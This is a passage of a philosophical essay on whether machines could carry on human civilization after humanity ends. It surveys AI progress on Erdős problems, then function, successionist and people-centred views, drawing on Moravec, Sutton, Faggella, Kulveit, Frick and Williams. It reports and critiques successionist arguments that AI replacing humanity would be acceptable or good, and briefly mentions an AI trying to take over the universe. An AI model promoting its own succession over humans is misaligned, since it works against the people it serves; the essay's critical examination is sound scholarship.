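Machines have done much better in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI systems had made significant contributions to mathematical research on their own by July 2026, for example on the unit distance problem. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten further advances by its Astra model, including solutions to three problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are dramatically changing how people do mathematical research.

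OpenAI supplied proofs of the ten results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, this removes the need to trust the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and to judge whether the result matters. None of the ten had been through peer review when OpenAI announced them.

An earlier claim shows why people check AI results. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, and Weil withdrew the claim.

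*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a more systematic test. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August, based on their difficulty and mathematical interest. Five AI systems then tried to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 per cent). Most professional mathematicians would probably solve none under the same conditions.

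By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI (2026). This figure includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure how many humans mathematics needs. The difference between two and 17 could come from larger budgets, other models, people guiding the AI, or people working without it.

### Laboratories and inherited ideas

Success in mathematics may not carry over to sciences that depend on experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) expects AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Unlike a proof in Lean, which needs only a computer and electricity, a new drug requires cells, animals or patients, and people or robots to look after them.

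In any science, it can be hard to tell how much of a result came from the machine, as it was with Weil's ten problems. When a model has been trained on most of what people have written, and scientists also describe their unpublished results to it, its output may look new but come largely from a person. Once someone claims to have had the result first, others can investigate the claim.

Without humans, the difference would affect how long discovery could last. Machines that inherited every library and laboratory notebook would also inherit thousands of half-finished ideas, and might work through them impressively for decades. But these ideas would eventually run out, like the spare parts of a factory that can't make its own. The machines would have closure in information only if they could keep finding promising questions after that, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents were weakest at recognising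 which lines of research deserved more time.

### Whether it is discovery if nobody understands it

The evidence so far concerns what machines can do. But some people think science exists so that humans can understand the world, and they would say it had stopped even if machines went on producing correct results forever.

Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, published in *Nature* in 2000, is written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. Enhanced "metahumans" have advanced science beyond what ordinary people can follow. The journal has received no original research for 25 years, and human scientists now interpret what the metahumans have published and work out how their inventions function. The metahumans still do science, but ordinary people no longer contribute to it. The editorial's fictional writer argues that trying to understand it is still worthwhile.

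In *On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They think scientists would not be fully satisfied without knowing how the oracle made its predictions. Krenn and colleagues regard understanding as one of the main aims of science and describe three ways AI could serve it: by revealing things that people can't otherwise observe, by inspiring new ideas, and by understanding something itself and explaining it. They propose a test for the third. A human student learns a theory from a teacher, which may be a machine, and a human referee then questions the two separately. If the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations, the teacher counts as understanding the theory.

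This test needs at least two humans, but only as examiners. A machine that could have passed it would presumably still understand the theory after everyone had died, just as a teacher still understands calculus after the students leave.

Other people would say that a result is a discovery if it is true, tested and usable. Aspirin relieved headaches for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. When John Vane worked out the mechanism in 1971, scientists also counted that as a major discovery. The example suggests that an explanation adds something to a working treatment, but it doesn't settle whether a human has to understand the explanation.

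How many humans discovery needs depends on which of the two definitions is used. If a discovery is something a human comes to understand, it needs at least one human, however capable machines become. If it is a tested result that something can use, humans are needed only if machines can't do the work. A definition could also include understanding that isn't human, and the answer would then depend on whether what happens inside the machines amounts to understanding.

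Defining science so that it requires humans doesn't support the claim that production needs them. Under that definition, humans are part of science as singers are part of a choir, but nothing breaks down if they stop. A machine that found a substitute for copper could keep the power plants running whether or not anyone was left to understand why the substitute worked. A defender of the remainder view would still have to show that machines couldn't find one.

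The definition also doesn't specify how many people are enough. Strictly, one person who understood one theorem would satisfy it, but few people would call that a living science. If every field needed someone who understood its latest results, the number would depend on how quickly people can read, and it would rise as machines produced results faster.

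## The view that a machine civilization would carry ours on

On the function view, civilization would survive even if every human died at once, as long as machines kept its knowledge, production and discovery going. The argument for this view starts from the fact that civilizations already outlive their members. Nobody who was alive in 1900 is alive today, but hardly anyone would say that the civilization of 1900 has ended. Its people passed it on by teaching their children and apprentices.

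A civilization's language and tools don't have to last either. Few English speakers can read the English of the year 1000, and fewer still could plough a field with oxen. If a civilization can replace all its people, language and tools and still survive, it presumably doesn't consist of any of them. What lasts is a line of knowledge and practice that each generation receives, uses, adds to and hands on. Machines that could do the same would be the next generation. Buterin seems to assume this when he speaks of an AI continuing civilization.

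The argument resembles the old puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one until none of the original wood remained. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, suggested the puzzle as a starting point for thinking about the meaning of life once AI is very powerful. The puzzle also helps show the argument's weak point. In the usual story the owners replace wood with wood, and every past generation of a civilization has also been human, so history shows only that a civilization can survive having its people replaced by other people.

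A defender can answer that a plank is there to keep the water out, and a steel plate does that just as well. This is a good answer if people matter to a civilization only for the jobs they do in it, which holders of the people view deny. History can't settle the disagreement because no civilization has had nonhuman successors.

### Moravec, Minsky and Sutton

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined robots that could think and act as humans do, and could carry on our cultural evolution "without us, and without the genes that built us". Culture still depended completely on living people, he wrote, but machines were doing more of its upkeep every year. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he expected culture to pass directly from one generation of them to the next.

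In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) explains this view by distinguishing biological heredity, which passes through DNA, from cultural heredity, which passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. The two have always gone together, but he thinks fully intelligent robots would let cultural heredity exist by itself. Society could then run "increasingly well without us", with machines managing the companies and doing the research.

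He doesn't say that humans have to die for this to happen. In the 1991 essay, humans keep the Earth as a nature preserve, with support from space, while the machines expand into the rest of the universe. His timetable was much too optimistic. He expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and imagined them cooking gourmet meals and weeding lawns. The delay doesn't count against the function view, because robots that arrive later could inherit a culture just as well.

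In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, answers yes, but adds that the robots "will be our children". He mostly had in mind people who turn themselves into machines. They would replace worn-out organs, then add to their brains, and finally replace their brains entirely. He therefore saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace "us". His route is easier to accept as a continuation than the one in the thought experiment, because someone who changed gradually might still be the same person at the end. In the thought experiment, everyone dies and separate machines carry on.

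Minsky's complaint that traditional ethics treats only individuals as valuable is more helpful to the function view. He wants us also to consider "the super-persons we call cultures" and the growing systems we call sciences. If a culture is something like a person, it might outlive its members as a body outlives its cells.

Minsky's figures also allow a rough check of Moravec's claim that most of the information we inherit is already cultural. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits at two bits each. Minsky puts the complete works of Shakespeare at about 130 million bits, so a genome holds about as much information as 46 copies. Any large library holds far more. Moravec is therefore probably right about the amounts, but the amount of information in each inheritance doesn't determine which matters more.

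Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from experience. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described four great stages of the universe: dust and stars, then planets, then life, and now designed entities. Unlike living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, designed minds could understand themselves and so change themselves in new ways. Sutton thinks we should be proud of giving rise to them.

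Moravec's machines continue something of ours, but people could take pride in a new stage of the universe even if it continued nothing of ours. Sutton says it is "our choice" whether to count AIs as part of humanity. If he is right, no discovery about the machines could prove that they were carrying on our civilization. The people in the thought experiment would also have to choose before that night, since nobody would be left to choose afterwards.

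### How astronomers use the word

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence already use "civilization" in a way that doesn't require living members. In 1961 Frank Drake proposed an equation for the number of civilizations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect. In a shortened form, it is

N = B × L

N is the number of detectable civilizations at any time. B is the number that appear each year, which Drake broke down into six factors, such as how often stars form and how often life arises on suitable planets. L is the average number of years a civilization sends out signals.

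In the Drake equation, L is the length of time a civilization sends detectable signals, and its definition doesn't require the civilization's people to be alive. Suppose one such civilization appears every century, its people last for 1,000 years, and their machines keep transmitting for another 9,000. L is then 10,000 years and N, the number of detectable civilizations, is 100, but in about 90 of them the people are dead. An astronomer who picked up a signal from one of those 90 would still report finding a civilization.

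This is evidence about how people use the word, but it gives the function view little support. The astronomers' usage depends on what a telescope can detect, and a telescope can't show who is running the transmitter. By that usage, ancient Rome wouldn't count because it sent no signals, while a lone beacon that repeated one message for 9,000 years would count, even though nothing there was learning, making or discovering anything. Someone who holds the function view would have to say that the beacon's civilization had ended.

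### Whether inheriting a library is enough

Suppose explorers from another star reach an empty Earth in 10,000 years, learn to read our books and adopt our mathematics. Most of us would say they had learned from our civilization, not continued it. Similarly, we still divide the hour into sixty minutes because the Sumerians counted in sixties, but nobody thinks we are continuing Sumerian civilization.

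A defender might reply that Sumer was only one civilization, and that civilization in general, the growing stock of knowledge to which the Sumerians contributed, never stopped. The machines would then only have to keep adding to the stock. But the explorers would add to it too, so they would also be carrying on our civilization. Some people would accept this, and the function view seems to commit them to it, since it doesn't restrict who or what can carry a civilization on. Calling the civilization "ours" would then mean only that some of its knowledge had come from us.

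A better reply is that machines would come to our library already shaped by it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports a conversation with a researcher from a major AI company who was untroubled by the thought of human extinction. He said that because developers had trained AIs on human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on. He has a point. A language model learned even how to form a sentence from our writing, so in that respect it is more like a child than like the explorers, who would arrive with a culture of their own.

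Machines that learned from our writing might not keep up the practices it describes. An AI population that needed neither food nor medicine could give up farming and surgery, and might have no use for marriage law or dance music. It could keep our cookbooks in memory without anybody ever cooking a meal. Moravec expects something similar for our biology, which he says would be safe "in libraries at least".

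A sealed vault of books would carry civilization on without any machines if storage were enough. If civilization has to be practiced, the machines would be continuing our engineering and perhaps our science, but little else. People who hold the function view could accept this narrower claim, since they say knowledge, production and discovery must go on. But their opening argument was about everything one generation hands to the next, and most people spend more of their lives on meals, families and quarrels than on discovery.

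### Whether the machines have to descend from us

The essay *Why I am not a successionist* argues that descent matters even when the successors are good. It contrasts our evolution from chimps with an imaginary case in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The essay argues against preferring an AI successor to our actual descendants, even if the AI would do more good, but accepts that a worthy AI successor would be desirable if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

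The llamas' takeover does seem like an end for the chimps, but that could be either because the llamas aren't related to them in the right way or because the llamas don't seem to have learned anything from the chimps. If the chimps had raised the llamas and taught them everything they knew, the takeover would look less like conquest and more like adoption, and adoptive parents don't usually think their family has died out. Present AI systems fall somewhere between the two cases. Companies train them on our best books, but largely to sell the systems' work, which is closer to the llamas' upbringing than to a child's.

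A machine civilization could also descend from ours without remembering that humans existed. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, summarise a 1938 story by Robert Moore Williams in which three robots from a distant planet visit Earth to find out where they came from. They are surprised to learn that humans designed their ancestors and took them along when fleeing a dying Earth. The humans died on the way, and the robots settled another world and evolved there.

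In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), which Taylor and Dorin also describe, the last two humans take comfort that "the children of men still live" in the machines that will outlast them. Their comfort is easier to share because Campbell's machines both descend from humans and remember them.

The function view needs some kind of link to us. Machines on a distant planet might happen to work out all our theorems and build identical chips without ever having heard of us. If our civilization were destroyed, it would be very odd to say that it survived because theirs was just like it. Defenders can require that the knowledge come from us, which rules out the distant planet but not the explorers. To rule out the explorers too, they could require that the work never stop, or that we made whatever carries it on. The machines in the thought experiment would pass both tests, because we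 built them and they were already running the power plants the day before. But a defender who adds these conditions has conceded that history matters as well as function.

### If the result were unrecognizable

Moravec writes that a world of self-improving machines would differ from our living world as much as ours differs from the lifeless chemistry that came before it. If he is right, it is hard to say what part of our civilization the machines would have continued.

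The usual reply is that our civilization would be unrecognizable to our medieval ancestors, yet we don't conclude that theirs ended. Suppose each generation of 25 years replaces a tenth of what it inherited. After 500 years only 12 per cent of the original is left, and after 1,000 years only 1.5 per cent, though each generation still shares 90 per cent of its practices with the one before. Perhaps the small steps make it the same civilization, since the amount that survives from the beginning can't. Machines might change as much in one year as we do in 25, leaving only 12 per cent after 20 years, but their steps could be just as small.

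This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a machine civilization couldn't be ours because it would look strange. But Moravec's comparison also suggests that an unbroken series of small changes can end in something that doesn't continue what it began with. Life presumably developed from lifeless chemistry through many small steps, and few people would say that a bacterium is carrying on what the chemicals were doing.

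The medieval visitor would also recognize more than the reply implies. Aeroplanes and antibiotics would be baffling, but people still bring up children, bury their dead and argue about wills. A baby from the year 1300 who grew up today would probably turn out much like everyone else. A defender of the reply could say these things belong to human life and not to civilization, but someone who holds the people view would reject that distinction.

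Sutton also expects values to keep changing, so that children's values seem strange to their parents and grandparents. Patel had already argued that descent from us isn't much comfort, since Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. A machine civilization could therefore be terrible even if it was plainly a continuation of ours.

### Predicting succession and welcoming it

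Someone could hold the function view and still think that replacing humanity would be a crime. A newspaper that sacks its whole staff and keeps publishing may still be the same newspaper, but the staff have good reason to object. Successionism adds the claim that replacing humanity would be acceptable or good.

Sutton both predicts succession and encourages people to feel positive about it, but he gives separate reasons for the two. The prediction has four steps:

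1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. "Inevitable" seems too strong. Halting research everywhere is hard without a single world view, but rivals can sometimes agree on a limit even when they agree on little else. The steps of his argument also don't imply that humans would die out, or that whatever gained power would preserve any part of our civilization.

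Patel accepts all four steps but still wants to make sure the change is good for humans. Sutton is optimistic because he sees AI as a success in humanity's long effort to understand itself, and because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". He wants any change to be voluntary. But when asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

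Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has tried to turn this kind of welcome into a movement. He wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence with such abilities and moral worth that people would be glad to have it run the government and decide the future of life in humanity's place (Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*). Faggella held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, and another at the New York Academy of Sciences that September.

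A Vox reporter attended the New York event, as did people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help to shape American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Some guests hoped to enhance humans or merge them with machines, and a biologist thought only a select group would make it through the merger. Others wanted descendants that had left humanity behind altogether.

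Vox says that successionism is no longer a fringe view. This claim is worth taking seriously because of where the guests work, but the guest list of an invitation-only event can't show how many people in AI agree with Faggella. His remark to Carson suggests that he doesn't expect majority support anywhere else.

Faggella is also a doubtful example of the function view. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and he asks whether AI might carry it further. If machines kept every factory and laboratory running but experienced nothing, consciousness would have ended. He therefore seems closer to the conditional view. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* does too, since it treats AIs as more acceptable successors if they are clearly distinct individuals. Other successionists argue that artificial lives could be better than ours, which isn't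 an argument about continuing civilization.

Torres, a philosopher and a fierce critic of the movement, accuses many of its members of using the term "human extinction" misleadingly. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. People who count their machine successors as part of "humanity" can say that they oppose human extinction when they object only to the final kind. The complaint is fair, but the function view doesn't depend on this ambiguity. Its holders can admit that humanity would be extinct and claim only that its civilization had survived.

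### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, tries to explain why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad about becoming obsolete, and they have grown up believing that technological progress makes life better. These thoughts are uncomfortable to hold together. Kulveit argues that cultural evolution tends to favor beliefs that remove the discomfort, and successionism does this very well. Builders who accept it can believe that they are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good.

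The explanation is plausible, though Kulveit supports it with quotations and general psychology, not with a study of how anyone came to hold the view. It also doesn't show that successionism is false. A patient may believe a lump is harmless because the alternative is frightening, and the lump may still be harmless. Similarly, Moravec's argument about two kinds of heredity has to be judged on its merits, however people feel about its conclusion.

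Kulveit's account could still affect how much weight we give other people's opinions. If AI researchers would tend to become successionists whether or not the view was correct, the fact that some have is poor evidence for it. But such explanations are easy to produce for any side. One reader objected that Kulveit could have written much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments.

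Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and he gives separate reasons in an appendix. One is that its defenders often argue for a modest claim, that some form of succession might one day happen and even be desirable, and then treat this as support for whatever succession is likely if nobody intervenes. People who hold the function view can easily make the same mistake. Machines could in principle carry on our science and much else, but whether the first ones able to run the world without us would do so depends on what their makers trained them to do.

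## The view that civilization is preserved only if people are

On the people view, a civilization is a way of living that people share, and its power plants, mines and laboratories are equipment for that life. Civilization has therefore not survived in the thought experiment, even though the equipment still runs. The case is like a theatre whose whole company has died, where machines still raise the curtain every evening, change the scenery, dim the lights and repair the roof. Nobody would say that the theatre's tradition of acting had survived.

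People who hold this view can still think that civilization requires more than living human bodies. The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a virus that leaves everyone alive but takes away their ability to reason, so that nobody can use complex language, make art or discover anything. Civilization would then be lost even though the population was the same size.

The weak point of the theatre comparison is its assumption that the machines are equipment. Someone who holds the function view will say that the machines are the new theatre company, and that acting continues if robots perform *Hamlet* and write new plays. A defender of the people view then has to explain why the actors must be human.

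Philosophers have offered several explanations, but most concern the survival of humanity, so applying them to civilization takes an extra step. Whether we have preserved something often depends on what we valued in it. When a parish church loses its congregation and becomes a concert hall, people who went there to worship have lost what they valued, even though those who loved the stonework may be satisfied. If civilization is worth preserving because people live it, machines that carried on without us would not preserve what made it valuable.

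### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Billions of people would die if humanity went extinct tonight, but billions will also die if humanity carries on, many of them horribly and before their time, as Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. The main difference seems to be that if humanity carries on, other people will survive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

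Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views on human extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the deaths and suffering involved in bringing it about. On further-loss views, the loss of whatever humanity would have gone on to be or do makes it worse. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

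On one common view, the further loss from extinction is the enormous number of happy lives it would prevent. This is poor support for the view that civilization is preserved only if people are, since happy machines might do just as well. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them.

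Frick (2017) gives a different reason in *On the survival of humanity*. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such value is to sustain the thing that has it. We don't have to produce as much of it as possible, because cherishing or protecting something doesn't commit us to wanting more of it. In Finneron-Burns's example, we can want the Great Sphinx to last without wanting a second one.

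This difference matters when something valuable is replaced. Suppose a gallery burns a painting and hangs one of greater artistic value in its place. The collection is now more valuable, but the gallery has not looked after the first painting. Similarly, on Frick's account, a machine civilization could contain more of value than ours and still not make up for our failure to sustain humanity.

Machines might still qualify as part of what we should sustain. Frick mentions language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a sense of history as things that make humanity special. Machines could in principle have all of these. Frick also imagines a series of human generations that know nothing of one another, each starting from scratch. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Machines that remembered us and continued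 our work would have the connection to the past that these people lack. So his argument rules out replacing humanity with something better, but leaves open whether such machines would replace humanity or continue it.

Another difficulty, according to Finneron-Burns, is that people die, so humanity is less like a sphinx, which lasts, than a forest, which survives only if new trees grow. Valuing humanity therefore commits us to creating at least some new people. Frick accepts that we shouldn't allow extinction, but his remark about not needing more of a thing leaves open how many people we do need.

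### Work that needs someone to come after us

Samuel Scheffler asks why humanity's survival matters to people alive now. He imagines that you will live a full life but know that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He expects that many things you now care about would seem pointless, even though the disaster wouldn't shorten your life. In a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that our own survival matters less to us than we tend to suppose, and humanity's survival matters more. He doesn't deny that people are terrified of dying. But most of us lead lives full of things we value while knowing that we will die, and he thinks this would be far harder if we knew that humanity was about to disappear.

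Whether machine successors would help depends on the project. A cancer researcher would find no comfort in them, since machines don't get cancer. A mathematician who left a conjecture unproved might be happy for a machine to prove it. A composer who wanted to be heard would need to know whether the machines had any experience of hearing music.

The force of Scheffler's argument also depends on how a person feels about extinction. If the AI researcher who spoke to Vox is really untroubled by the thought of it, the argument gives him no reason to want human successors in particular. Scheffler relies on what he calls our "supposed reactions" to doomsday, and people may be bad at predicting how they would react.

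The argument also doesn't quite fit the thought experiment. If everybody dies tonight without warning, nobody has time to despair. Scheffler explains what living people would lose by expecting extinction, which is different from what would be missing from the world afterwards. A population that wrongly believed it had a long future could value things just as well as one that was right.

### What the living owe the dead

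Suppose that everyone alive freely agreed to let humanity end. The living would have consented and future people would never exist, so it is hard to say whom the decision would wrong. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, answer that it would wrong the dead. Our forebears gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, they argue, and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

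Finneron-Burns's *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) makes two objections. First, it isn't clear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If a woman works double shifts for twenty years to put her children through school, and the benefits are realised when they graduate, their decision not to have children doesn't diminish her sacrifice. It does so only if the benefits are supposed to continue for as long as she has descendants. Second, the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from being brought into existence. If they don't, descendants who never exist aren't deprived of anything.

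Kaczmarek and Beard think of a sacrifice as a kind of trust. Someone who gives something up for your good entrusts you with a duty to get as much value from it as you can. This makes the argument more favorable to machines than it first appears. If a chemist ruined her health to discover a new element, machines that built a thousand years of chemistry on her work might get more value from her sacrifice than we ever would. But a soldier who died so that his village could live in peace didn't die for machines. Probably most people who have made sacrifices had particular people in mind, and few thought about the distant future.

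The argument also applies only to people who choose extinction. If a plague kills everyone, nobody has betrayed the dead, though civilization is in the same state either way. The argument is therefore better as a case against successionism than as a case for any view of what civilization is.

### Preferring our own kind

Partiality to one's own kind can be a reason to oppose replacing humans, even if humans have nothing that machines lack. Nina Panickssery, who wrote *Why I am not a successionist*, concedes that a definition of moral value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes AI successors because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would certainly not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She objects that successionists deny this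 preference altogether.

The comparison is powerful because hardly anyone thinks a relative should be replaced when someone better is available. You would refuse to exchange your sister for a woman who was 20 per cent kinder, whether or not the figure was accurate. Your refusal wouldn't imply that other people should prefer your sister to their own. In the discussion under her post, Panickssery says it would be weird to expect other people to favour her family. She expects them to agree more generally that people should be free to put their own families first and that the species should go on existing.

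She also describes the preference as hardwired by biology. One reader replied that this is no reason to act on it, giving the example of their own hardwired preference for hurting opponents, which they work hard to suppress. Another reader thought the analogy unfair, since a preference for humans need not sabotage our other goals the way a taste for revenge does. The first reader answered that it could, because a world full of humans might leave no room for sentient AIs, whose happiness would also be worth having. The same reader added that people can love those who aren't their kin, and could imagine loving an artificial successor as much as a grandchild, but would want to meet it first.

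The objection defeats the appeal to biology, but the argument doesn't depend on it. People who think carefully about their love for their families usually decide to keep it, wherever it came from. The same may be true of their attachment to humanity, though attachments can change. One participant in the discussion thought that most people might eventually decide that deliberately having an unenhanced child was a form of child abuse. If they did, the preference that supports the people view today might support something else.

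Some opponents of successionism claim that humanity has a right to continue that requires no "objective" justification. They argue that a family can keep its house without proving that nobody else would make better use of the land, and that humanity may likewise keep its part of the universe even if somebody proves that another arrangement would be better.

But anyone can claim such a right. AI developers could use it to refuse to justify their plans, and so could an AI trying to take over the whole universe. A defender can answer that the right covers only what people already have and gives nobody permission to take more. Even then, it wouldn't stop machines from replacing us without force, which might happen if people sold them their land and had fewer children each generation.

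Toby Handfield argues that the case for prolonging our species will always depend heavily on partiality, because the strongest reasons to delay its end come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may favour continuing for a while, but he expects them eventually to favour stopping. Our descendants may then have to choose between acting on partial or impartial reasons.

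### Whether this is a prejudice

Critics call this kind of partiality speciesism. They say that favouring humans merely because they are human is like favouring white people because they are white. The philosopher Bernard Williams replied in his essay "The Human Prejudice", which *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends.

Williams agrees that humans have no cosmic importance, since he thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. In his view, humans simply matter more to us. Critics usually want to replace being human with some other property, such as rationality or self-awareness, and Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because we care about them, then being human counts too, because we also care about that. If the critic says it is just better for the world to contain rational beings, Williams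 thinks this assumes that our abilities are "being cheered on by the universe".

Williams also thinks favouring humans differs from racism. Racists tend to offer reasons, such as supposed differences in intelligence, that turn out to be excuses, whereas people who rescue somebody because "it's a human being" usually aren't hiding a further reason. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could also stop giving reasons and treat race as basic. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and never claimed the difference proved that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. This is a fair defence of Williams, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the racist who gives no reasons. A teaching outline of the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raises the more general question of which group loyalties are acceptable.

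Part of Williams's answer is that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves and demand equal treatment, whereas other animals never will. That may work for animals, but it works much less well for machines, which can already talk. If they one day asked why they didn't count as members of our civilization, this part of his answer would not apply to them.

Williams imagined aliens who could argue with us, who were wiser and better than we are, and who concluded that the universe would be improved if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. He compared people who resist them to an ethnic or cultural group that refuses to let another absorb it. He knew such loyalty can be dangerous, but he thought it was a perfectly intelligible ethical idea, and that we already have the same idea about our species. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the question he thought was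 left when the aliens turned hostile: "Which side are you on?" The website defends animal experiments, though Williams thought concern for other animals was part of being humane.

The worthy successor Dan Faggella wants would be much like these aliens, except that we would have built it. Williams gives us a good reason to refuse it, even if it really would be better. But loyalty to one side isn't evidence of what the other side can do. The aliens might conquer the Earth, learn our mathematics and run our hospitals well, and someone could expect all of this and still die fighting them.

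### Uploaded people and altered descendants

Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on chromosomes or on who can interbreed with whom. He imagines a discovery that half of all humans are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be much bothered, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau answers that it shows only that the biological classification doesn't matter. The everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics, and people made of silicon would still fit it.

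This saves Williams's view, but it also weakens any claim that machines could never count. We would accept the silicon people because they had grown up with us, married us and argued with us. Being human would then depend partly on sharing a human life. The machines in the thought experiment would not qualify, because they have only run the power plants, but a machine that had lived among us for eighty years might have a stronger claim.

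Uploading is a harder test, in which a mind is transferred from a brain to a computer that imitates the brain's workings closely enough to keep the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. If everybody uploaded and no biological humans were left, Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended, because she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Nick Bostrom instead defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agent we created.

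Finneron-Burns admits that anyone who insists on bodies has to explain why they matter. Drawing on Williams, she suggests that it matters to us that our own kind does these things because we feel kinship with it. But kinship might support the opposite conclusion. Suppose your brother uploaded himself and rang the next day to ask how your mother was. You might doubt that it was really him, but if you were convinced that it was, you would still consider him family.

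Panickssery is open to uploading under some conditions. She imagines that she and her family are uploaded and their descendants evolve very quickly inside the computer before returning to repopulate the world. She thinks this might be fine if the simulation definitely had no bugs and everybody in it lived an equally real life. Every generation would have to live out their whole lives, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they might produce. She is unsure about editing her own genes one at a time until she became her own remote descendant, but leans towards accepting it if she could reflect on and endorse each step.

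Panickssery's condition that the person endorse each change improves on the idea that change is harmless as long as the steps are small, because even a tiny change could be one that nobody wanted. But each step may alter the person who judges the next one. The hundredth version of Panickssery might approve of a hundred-and-first that would have horrified the original.

*In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) contrasts Williams with transhumanists, who favour enhancing people genetically and tend to think there is nothing special about belonging to our species. The loyalty to our species that Williams defends can give us a reason to be wary of such changes. But if Grau is right that the everyday idea of a human being has no exact boundary, we can't use that loyalty to determine exactly when altered descendants would stop being human.

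We may not have to decide about the most extreme cases soon. Astral Codex Ten doubts that people will merge with AI by default, noting that surgeons could already implant swords in our arms, but nobody wants this. A real merger would involve rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still yours. On the people view, it would be equally unclear whether a population of such minds was continuing our civilization.

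### How many people it takes to have a civilization

The people view implies that civilization needs some humans, but the number doesn't depend on how much labour is needed, so it would stay the same even if machines did every job. The 3,000 workers left in the earlier example of 99.99 per cent automation might keep production going without making up a civilization if each lived alone beside a remote pumping station.

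One survivor is probably too few to preserve civilization. The last speaker of a language may know every word of it but has nobody to speak it with. The last human could remember our laws and read our novels, but could not marry, trade, vote or argue. Civilization might survive in this person's memory for a few decades, until they died.

Finneron-Burns discusses a case in which only one man and one woman survive, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. The species isn't extinct, but she thinks humanity is over, and suspects most of us would see little point in this kind of survival. Even Bostrom, whose definition of humanity has no minimum size, would count a small population living in misery as an existential catastrophe.

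She compares asking how many humans make up humanity to asking how many grains of sand make a heap, and takes the lack of a clear answer as evidence that humanity isn't just a collection of people. Vagueness alone doesn't support that conclusion. A forest is a collection of trees even though nobody knows how many trees it takes to make one, and we can still be sure that two are too few and a million are enough.

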